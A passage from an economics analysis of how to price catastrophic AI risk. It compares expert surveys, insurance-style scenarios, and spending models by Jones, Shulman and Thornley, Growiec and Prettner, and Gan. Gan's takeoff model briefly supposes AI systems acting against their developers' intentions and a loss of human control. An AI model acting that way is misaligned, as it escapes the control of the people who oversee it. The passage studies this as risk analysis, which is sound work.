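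The format of a question can matter even more than who answers it. The institute asked college graduates how likely it was that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5 percent. When it gave a similar group the odds of other rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. AI researchers have thought more about the subject than most graduates, but few have practice estimating small probabilities.

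No published survey appears to ask the second question. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About a third preferred slower progress, slightly more preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. Climate scientists agree that lower emissions mean less warming, but AI researchers disagree about whether less development would help. Some would give a negative answer, meaning that a cut would increase the risk.

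A government could respond to this spread of opinions by starting with a low price. Budolfson (2023), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Humility, and Overlapping Consensus on Climate Policy*, suggests setting a carbon tax at a level that the true SCC has a 95 percent chance of reaching or exceeding. He thinks people with very different politics could support such a tax. The same rule for AI would probably give a tax of zero, because more than one expert in twenty thinks the added risk is negligible or negative. The rule would also discard the high estimates, which account for most of the expected harm.

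### Scenarios and underwriters

An expert who gives a single probability for "catastrophe" may be leaving out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for finding more of these dangers. They borrow from a US government programme that supports terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind speed.

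For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story. One example in the proposal is a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves it in New York subway cars. Insurance underwriters would estimate the probability of the event and the losses if it happened. The agency would combine these estimates with data from real incidents, publish the total, and write another story. The expected loss from each type of event is its frequency times its average loss. Each round adds events that an analyst using only past incidents would miss.

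Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another to estimate the numbers, so that the writers' fears don't influence the estimates. The underwriters might still overestimate the likelihood of detailed stories. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding detail can't make a story more likely. Nothing in the procedure would correct this error, because there are no data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The formal model allows for errors in the loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero.

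The model also assumes that the average loss is finite and that the distribution of losses has no fat tail in Weitzman's sense. The procedure therefore can't settle his dispute with Nordhaus, and the agency would still have to decide how bad the worst case could be.

As proposed, the process estimates the total risk from frontier AI, not the risk per unit of development. An agency could adapt it by giving underwriters each scenario twice, once with companies developing AI at their present speed and once at a slower one. The difference between the estimated probabilities would show how much the slower pace changes the risk, which no survey has asked about. The underwriters would have to judge whether a terrorist could have used an older model or a rival's instead. Experts could help them with this more easily than with a general question about the end of humanity.

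### More than one catastrophe

A society that has estimated the social cost of AI risk also faces pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Pindyck showed that it can't value these risks one at a time. Averting all of them may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

This happens because the projects are large enough to change how rich people are. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves less money for the next, and each remaining dollar is then worth more. In the model, averting a catastrophe *i* is worth a share *w* of consumption forever and costs a share *τ* (tau). Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of welfare:

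*B*ᵢ = (1 − *w*ᵢ)^(1−*η*) − 1 and *K*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*ᵢ)^(1−*η*) − 1

Benefits add across projects and costs multiply, so society should choose the set of projects that maximizes (1 + the sum of the *B*s) divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s.

Suppose *η* is 2 and there are two catastrophes. Averting either one alone is worth 20 percent of consumption and costs 18 percent. Doing nothing scores 1. Averting one scores 1.25 / 1.22, or about 1.025, and averting both scores 1.50 / 1.49, or about 1.009. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the best choice is to do only one. If each cost 15 percent, the best choice would be to do both.

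The value of averting one catastrophe also depends on the others. If a society expects other disasters to make it poorer, it will value protection more, since it will need each dollar more. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck extended the model to catastrophes that kill people and estimated that avoiding major pandemics alone is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption.

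These interactions are negligible for a single training run with a one-in-a-million risk. They become important for a programme that would remove most of the risk from AI, especially if it required giving up a lot of growth. AI could also make some of the other catastrophes more likely, for example by helping someone engineer a virus. An agency that calculated a separate price for each danger might count the same deaths under both AI and pandemics.

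### Finite losses and unbounded ones

The dismal theorem applies only partly to AI. It depends on losses that can grow without limit, but the worst loss for people now alive is that all of them die. If an analyst values each life at a finite amount, the expected loss can't exceed the value of 8 billion lives, however likely that outcome is.

An analyst who is uncertain about the probability of a catastrophe can use the average, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. If the chance is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, the average is 5.05 percent. Weitzman's result came from averaging over spreads with no upper limit, whereas a probability can't go above 1.

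A single answer can still change the average greatly. Suppose three analysts think that a training run adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 3,000, and almost all of it comes from the first analyst. Without that analyst, the average would be about 1 in 200,000 and the price would be 67 times lower. Pindyck's trimming of outliers reduced the price of carbon by much less. An AI survey would therefore need to set its rule for outliers before anyone saw the answers.

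Counting future generations again leaves the loss with no clear limit. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites an estimate that for each human born so far, as many as a billion billion more could follow. Leigh distinguishes the total view, which counts the happiness of people who would otherwise have been born, from person-affecting views, on which extinction harms only people who already exist. The loss stays finite on person-affecting views.

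On the total view, the rate of pure time preference, *ρ*, has the same role as Weitzman's floor. The earlier calculation, with a constant population and the EPA's *ρ* of 0.2 percent, put the loss from extinction at 500 discounted years of life for each person alive today. If the population would otherwise have grown by 0.1 percent a year, the loss is 1,000 years, and if it would have grown by 0.2 percent a year forever, the loss is infinite. Allowing for other causes of extinction would make the loss finite again, but its size would then depend on how large that allowance was.

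Benefits can be unbounded too. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction and might even refuse to develop transformative AI if some risk remained. This conclusion reverses only under the assumption that people's well-being can keep rising without limit as they get richer. The gains from an AI boom can then outweigh the loss of humanity's future. This result depends on an assumption about people far richer than anyone alive today, just as Weitzman's infinity depends on one about people with almost nothing, and economists have no data on either group.

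## Estimates of what reducing AI extinction risk is worth

Economists have done more work on the value of cutting AI risk than on how much risk each unit of AI development adds. Jones's estimate, the most detailed, starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of AI killing everyone over the next decade or two is at least that high, which suggests that a similar effort might be worthwhile.

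Jones admits that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 percent of people.

### Jones's model

In the model, one person stands for the whole country. She divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on AI safety *x*. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as she spends more. She chooses *x* to maximize

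*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is her welfare from current consumption, and *V* is her welfare over the rest of her life if she survives. *β* discounts that later welfare at about 1 percent a year. She is selfish, so she gives no weight to people born later.

The risk depends on spending as follows:

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)]

*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* (phi) is the share of it that spending can remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. Jones sets *α* by asking what fraction, *ξ* (xi), of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. If *ξ* is one half, spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remaining removable risk.

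| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, *δ*₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove, *φ* | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP, *ξ* | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes, *T* | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Jones lowers this multiple to about 120 because he discounts the future and assumes the danger is ten years away, when someone who is 40 now will have 30 years left to live instead of 40. He sets *η*, the parameter for how fast extra income loses value, at 2.

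The best share of income to spend, *s*, then follows from three factors:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life)

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones first multiplies round numbers that he thinks are low, 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, and gets 1.8 percent of income. In the full baseline solution, effectiveness is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67 percent and the value of life is about 102. Their product is 0.188, which makes *s* 15.8 percent.

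### How much the model would spend

The next table shows how that result changes when we vary one input at a time. Spending is a share of GDP each year until the danger comes.

| Case | Spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
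| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best share to spend rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent as *ξ*, the effectiveness of spending, goes from 20 to 50 percent, but falls to 12.5 percent when *ξ* is 80 percent, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the risk reduction.

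The best choice is to spend nothing roughly when *ξ* × *T* × *W* is less than 1, where *W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline, *W* is 0.6 and the product is 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

Jones also drew all five inputs at random from the ranges above, 10 million times. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. He calculated each best share as if the true inputs were known. A government would have to choose one budget without knowing them, and its best budget could be higher or lower than these averages.

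In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk "optimal" in most of his scenarios. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, says only that spending this much "can be justified". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB.

### The value of one chance in 10,000

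None of these percentages is a social cost of frontier AI risk, because the model has no unit of AI development. Jones takes the development of AI as given and sets the initial risk as an input. The person in the model can pay for safety, but she can't reduce the risk by training fewer AI models or training them later. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research, but he doesn't estimate a tax rate.

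What an analyst can take from this work is the value of a given change in risk. With the inputs of the earlier illustration for Americans alone, a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies has a cost of

340 million × 1/10,000 × $10 million = $340 billion

That is 34,000 expected deaths. Their value comes to $1,000 for each person in the country, or about 1 percent of a year's GDP. If the catastrophe were ten years away, Jones's adjustments for age and discounting would reduce that value to about $230 billion.

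The $340 billion figure also casts doubt on Jones's spending results. At the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or 25 chances in 10,000. Removing each chance in 10,000 therefore costs about $1.2 trillion, more than three times the $340 billion it is worth. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

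The cause seems to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 version. The spending that lowers the risk lasts ten years, but the equation for the best share of GDP to spend counts only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. At an initial risk of 1 percent, the best budget would then be zero. Spending 8.3 percent of GDP would be optimal only if the initial risk were 5 percent, and spending 15.8 percent only if it were 10 percent. Most of the 10 million random draws would probably give zero too.

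With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending 1 percent of GDP would make sense only if the risk were about 2.6 percent or more. People who accept the median answers of 5 and 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers could still defend large budgets, although those answers don't refer to a single decade. If the risk is 1 percent, which Jones describes as fairly conservative, the case for large budgets depends on safety spending being more effective than he assumes.

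### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, and other authors assume that reducing risk is far cheaper. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that Americans have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, over the next decade. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, and they think it would lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

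They then do a standard cost-benefit analysis with deliberately cautious inputs:

- If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of being among them.
- Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
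- Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

With inputs they consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This programme costs about $40 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk it removes, compared with $1.2 trillion in Jones's baseline. The different dangers the two studies cover don't account for this thirtyfold gap. Both figures are judgments. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

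Their result also depends mostly on pandemics. Nearly all the money goes to measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and testing wastewater for new pathogens. They allow only about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and don't estimate how much of the reduction in risk comes from that spending.

An analyst who doesn't know how effective a programme would be can calculate how effective it must be to pay for itself. Spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 3 in a million. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years, or $3.1 trillion, would have to lower it by about 9 in 10,000, so the smaller budget needs much less evidence to justify it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. The first billions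 spent beyond that may reduce risk more than Jones's formula implies.

More money could also do harm. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's work, pointed out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worried about what would happen if a government spent $100 billion a year on the problem. Jones's risk function excludes the possibility of harm because more spending can only reduce risk in it.

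Doubts about whether safety research works matter less for a charge on AI development than for a safety budget, because the social cost of a training run doesn't depend on that research succeeding.

It is also unclear who would pay for safety. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that he doesn't say who would pay. She suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens. But a US government doing so would count only about 4 percent of the lives it protects. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

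### Accepting risk in exchange for growth

The calculations so far leave out how AI might benefit people if it goes well. In the earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year.

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra income loses value, as a rough calculation with the utility function from his later paper shows. If 40 more years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, each year is worth 4.5 times what a person consumes in it. With an *η* of 2, extra income loses value so fast that even unlimited consumption would raise this only to 5.5 times her current consumption. A selfish person whose income would otherwise stay the same should therefore accept at most an 18 percent chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. For 40 years of growth at 10 percent instead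 of 2 percent, she should accept at most about an 8 percent chance.

Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. If AI doubled a person's remaining life from 40 to 80 years without making her richer, a 50 percent chance of immediate death would exactly offset the gain. This reasoning covers only people alive now and assumes that the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, but someone who is already very old would bear the risk and gain few extra years.

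Growiec and Prettner get much lower figures. They imagine a planner who chooses between two futures. In one, no AI can do all human work, and the economy keeps growing at 1.75 percent a year. In the other, such AI takes over decisions from people and growth rises to 30 percent, but there is a chance that everyone dies at once. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 percent.

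| *η* | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

They prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual choices support, and use 1.5 as their main case. At 1.5, if extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would choose AI only if humanity had at least 196 more years.

The 0.28 percent figure depends on an unusually high value of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so subsistence for an average American would be little more than a dollar a year. With an *η* of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, nearly 100 times the 4.5 years implied by the official VSL. With 4.5 in place of 430 and everything else unchanged, the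 planner would accept a risk of about 20 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if AI goes ahead anyway. They use an *η* of 1 because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds because the economy in this case grows at 30 percent a year, which would bring consumption back to today's level in about seven years. The figure is therefore not comparable with Jones's 15.8 percent, which comes out of today's income.

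In practice, no planner makes this choice. Growiec and Prettner think it will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. The people who would bear most of the risk have no say, which is the usual reason for pricing an external cost.

### When everyone dies at once

Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers usually derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from what people say they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000, or from what people spend on safety products and the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The $340 billion figure applies to a risk of about that size, so the VSL's weakness for large risks barely affects it.

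But those studies are about deaths that leave the rest of society intact. Suppose each person in a town of 10,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. If the risks are independent, one person dies on average and the town survives. If a single event would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the town disappears. The VSL assigns both risks the same dollar value.

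Growiec and Prettner argue that people should fear a shared risk of death more than an equivalent individual one, because a group can replace individual members by having children but can't recover from losing everyone. They cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who concluded in a 2010 paper that evolution should favour this greater caution about shared risks. This could justify a value of life above the official VSL, though it isn't a reason to use one 100 times as high.

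Shulman and Thornley suggest another reason for a higher value. The EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, since dying of cancer tends to be worse. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, and it could also apply to some AI catastrophes.

One reason to use a lower value is that part of what a worker would pay for safety may be to spare his family grief and the loss of his wages, which they would not suffer if they died with him. Nobody has measured how large any of these adjustments should be. An agency that wanted an official figure would probably do best to keep the ordinary VSL and test how much the result changes at, for example, half and twice that value.

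### Asteroid defence and Covid-19

Governments also don't spend as if they believed these figures, which is another reason to doubt them. The United States spends little on asteroid defense, which could mean that voters value protection from extinction much less than the VSL implies.

A low budget can also mean that the danger is small. If an asteroid had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity in the next century, removing that risk would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans at the official VSL, or $34 million a year. Removing a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would be worth $3.4 trillion a year. Someone who valued lives consistently would spend 100,000 times as much on AI safety as on preventing the asteroid strike, if money could remove both risks. Defence against smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city, is worth some extra money.

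Spending may be too low for a risk because people neglect it. An opinion article in Insurance Journal (2017) welcomed Congress's decision to keep funding available for a mission to a near-Earth asteroid but argued that the total was still far too small for the danger. Most voters have never considered how much to spend on asteroids, whereas the value of a statistical life is based on choices about risks that people know they face.

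Covid-19 is a better test of what people will give up to reduce the risk of death. Americans gave up 4 percent of GDP, or about $3,400 a person. If that had removed the whole 0.3 percent risk of death, they would have paid about $1.1 million for each life saved, roughly a ninth of the official value of a statistical life. The true price was probably higher, since caution and shutdowns prevented only some of the deaths. But most of the people at risk were old and had fewer years to lose than the average American. Even at $1.1 million a life, removing a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction would be worth almost $40 billion to the US.

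### Adding later generations

The estimates above count only people alive today. Jones adds later generations by increasing *V*. He assumes that one future generation matters, that it is the same size as the present one, and that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. These assumptions triple the loss from extinction.

The best share of GDP to spend in his baseline then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The share less than triples because each further cut in consumption hurts more and removes less risk. In the random simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of draws where spending nothing is best falls from 33.1 to 15.0 percent. The problem with units affects these results too.

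The price of a given risk, however, is proportional to the loss. The table applies the earlier calculation of discounted years of life, with the same assumptions, to the $340 billion figure. *ρ* is the pure rate of time preference.

| Who counts | Multiple | Value of removing a 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 1 | $340 billion |
| Also one later generation, as in Jones | 3 | $1.0 trillion |
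| Also all later generations, *ρ* of 2% | 1.8 | $620 billion |
| Also all later generations, *ρ* of 1% | 3 | $1.0 trillion |
| Also all later generations, *ρ* of 0.2% | 13 | $4.4 trillion |
| Also all later generations, *ρ* of 0.1% | 26 | $8.7 trillion |

Counting one later generation in full has about the same effect as counting all of them with a *ρ* of 1 percent. When *ρ* is below 1 percent, most of the price depends on the moral choice of how much to count people who may never exist.

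Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not base policy on the view that the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad. On that view, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. In their examples, a government might build self-sufficient underground colonies and pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might fund this by cutting Social Security and medical care, which voters would not accept for long.

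They estimate that about 80 percent of the years of American life their programme would save belong to people already alive. They also think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce extinction risk nearly as much as one that gave great weight to the distant future.

Their compromise is to let people alive now decide how much to pay for humanity's long-term survival. For example, if enough of them would pay for a refuge that helps civilization recover after a disaster, the government should build it. The same approach would work for an AI price. An agency could survey people about what they would pay to protect later generations, beyond what they would pay to protect themselves, and add that amount to the $340 billion.

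## Models of how AI development adds to catastrophe risk

Economists need to estimate how much risk a unit of AI development adds before they can turn a dollar value for a given risk, such as $340 billion for a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, into a social cost. For the equivalent step, carbon economists use a climate model, which adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to what is already in the atmosphere and calculates the extra warming. Compute does not build up the way carbon dioxide does. When a training run ends, its electricity has turned into heat and its chips are free for other work.

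Training an AI system leaves behind a model, which its owner can copy at almost no cost, and the know-how its developers gained. Both make it easier to build a more capable model. The nearest counterpart to atmospheric carbon is therefore the capability of the most advanced AI systems, which keeps rising. Unlike the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, which grows with each added emission, this capability doesn't rise when a second company trains an equally capable model.

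Since at least 1976, environmental economists have written models in which the chance of a catastrophe depends on a stock that people control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) applies that structure to AI and adds a second, protective stock, which is everything people have learned about keeping AI systems safe.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model without a catastrophe

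The AI model closest to DICE in design is the subject of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built GATE to simulate how automation could change the economy. The model has three modules:

- The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 when Epoch AI wrote the paper, so a dollar bought roughly 10^18 calculations a year. Large projects pay more per calculation, because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips, and because chip factories take time to expand.
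- The automation module turns effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module turns automation into output, consumption and new investment, part of which goes back into AI.

Research spending makes compute cheaper by improving hardware and software. Companies have to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware, but they can run better software on the chips they already own. Epoch AI cites studies in which the computing power needed to reach a given result halved every 9 to 16 months.

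Even in GATE, the size of a training run doesn't fully determine what a system can do. Developers can make up for less training, within limits, by giving a model more computing power for each task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a model trained with 10^30 calculations performs like one trained with 10^31 when it gets 100 times as much computing power per task.

In GATE, a single planner chooses how much to invest so as to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. None of its three modules or two optional additions includes a catastrophe. One addition covers uncertainty about how much compute automation will require, and the other covers research benefits that spill over to people who didn't pay for them, which leads investors to spend too little. This spillover is the only external effect of AI research in the model, so a corrective payment based on GATE would be a subsidy.

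An analyst could still use GATE for the first step of an AI risk calculation, as the EPA used projections of population and emissions. GATE would project compute and automation with and without a small extra investment. Another model would have to convert the difference between the two projections into a change in the probability of catastrophe.

### AI's climate costs in DICE

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE and compares two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the other, AI is like a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100.

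AI adds emissions through its data centres and the extra economic activity it causes, but it also cuts some emissions and helps people adapt to a hotter climate. With weak climate policy, the net result is 0.1 °C of extra warming by 2100 in the modest scenario and 0.8 °C in the industrial-revolution scenario. The climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first scenario and a quarter in the second. Under an optimal carbon tax, they offset less than 4 percent in either.

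The only costs of AI in this model are damage from warming and spending to reduce emissions. It does not include loss of human control or engineered pandemics. A carbon price would already cover the harm that Ye and his colleagues measure, so an agency that also included that harm in a social cost of frontier AI risk would count it twice.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's work on racing labs does connect development to a hazard rate. The model covers a short period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outdoes top human scientists in every field. An index of capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between those two points. Its speed at any moment is

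speed = (productivity of research at *F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

*K* is the labs' compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share they use for capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the speed. Productivity rises tenfold between *F* = 0 and *F* = 1, since better AI helps build its successor.

In the baseline, labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. They reach the top of the capability index in 18 months, a pace Gan calls full speed. The first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

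The hazard rate has two parts, which safety knowledge, *S*, scales down:

hazard rate = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the **state hazard**, the danger per month of having AI of a given capability in the world. Each month, such a system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions, and people have more chances to misuse it. The term *k*(*F*) × speed is the **step hazard**, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how much capability the labs gain, not on how long they take, because going half as fast halves the step hazard each month but doubles the number of months.

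In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month when labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. A year at that rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

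In Gan's model, AI capability continues to cause danger, much as carbon dioxide already in the air continues to cause damage. New knowledge doesn't reduce the damage from that carbon dioxide, but each month of safety research reduces all the remaining danger from AI. The same capability is therefore much less dangerous if the world reaches it after two years of safety research rather than six months.

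Most of the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are a scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability index, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Gan uses the same model in a paper on risk ceilings to study whether developers can meet both a risk limit and a deadline. The papers are working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output.

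### The value of a month

In this model, slowing down lets labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it exposes the world to the state hazard at each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month the "value of a month". At full speed, one more month reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure, a net reduction of 0.083 after rounding.

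The balance changes during the takeoff. The table applies Gan's equations to a one-month pause in capability research, during which safety research continues and compute stops growing.

| When the pause happens | Change in cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 75% |
| At the start | −0.11 | 72% |
| Halfway up the capability index, at about month 15 | −0.03 | 74% |
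| Just before the end | +0.57 | 86% |

A pause lowers the risk if it comes more than about two months before the finish, and raises it if it comes later. At the start, the AI systems are not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard is still to come, so an extra month of safety research protects against a lot. Just before the end, the systems are at their most dangerous and almost no hazard remains for the research to reduce.

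The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan argues that an AI better than any human scientist, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If it couldn't, the hazard would continue after the takeoff, and a late pause would have more to protect against.

### One more percentage point of research

A pulse in this model is a small increase in the share of the whole industry's compute used for capability research, say from 50 to 51 percent, with the extra point taken from serving customers. The marginal effect follows in three steps.

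1. **Time saved.** Going from 50 to 51 percent is a 2 percent increase in research compute, which raises the speed by about 1 percent. That might seem to save 1 percent of 18 months, or 0.18 months. The actual saving is smaller, because labs that finish earlier have less time to benefit from growing compute. Gan's formula is (1 − e^(−*γT*)) / (*g* × *x*), where *g* is the monthly growth rate of compute (0.1155), *γ* is half of *g*, and *T* is 18 months. This gives 11.2 months per unit of *x*, or 0.112 months for one percentage point, which is between three and four days.
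2. **Added hazard.** Each month saved adds 0.083 to cumulative hazard, so 0.112 months adds about 0.0093.
3. **Added probability.** The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a small rise in *H* increases it by e^(−*H*) times as much. At full speed e^(−*H*) is 0.25, the chance that no catastrophe happens. The probability therefore rises by 0.25 × 0.0093, or about 0.23 percentage points.

At $340 billion for each 0.01 points, that would cost Americans nearly $8 trillion if the catastrophe killed everyone.

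If only one of the three labs raised its share by a point, it would add a third as much, or about 0.08 points, assuming its rivals did not respond. With carbon, an analyst can reasonably hold everyone else's emissions fixed while adding one tonne, but in a race, a rival may speed up or slow down when it sees another lab move. In Gan's baseline, rivals happen not to respond to a small change. If the prize for winning were larger relative to the labs' other business, rivals would speed up too, and one lab's extra point would do more harm.

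### How the marginal effect varies

The same three steps give very different answers under other assumptions. In each row below, Gan resets the model to match the stated length and total risk.

| Scenario at full speed | Months saved by one more point | Value of a month | Added hazard | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, 75% risk (baseline) | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.0093 | 0.23 points |
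| 18 months, 25% risk | 0.112 | 0.017 | 0.0019 | 0.14 points |
| 18 months, 10% risk | 0.112 | 0.0063 | 0.0007 | 0.06 points |
| 9 months, 75% risk | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.0032 | 0.08 points |
| 36 months, 75% risk | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.0158 | 0.39 points |

In the 25 percent case, a point of research adds a fifth as much hazard as in the baseline but more than half as much probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe is less likely to happen without that research.

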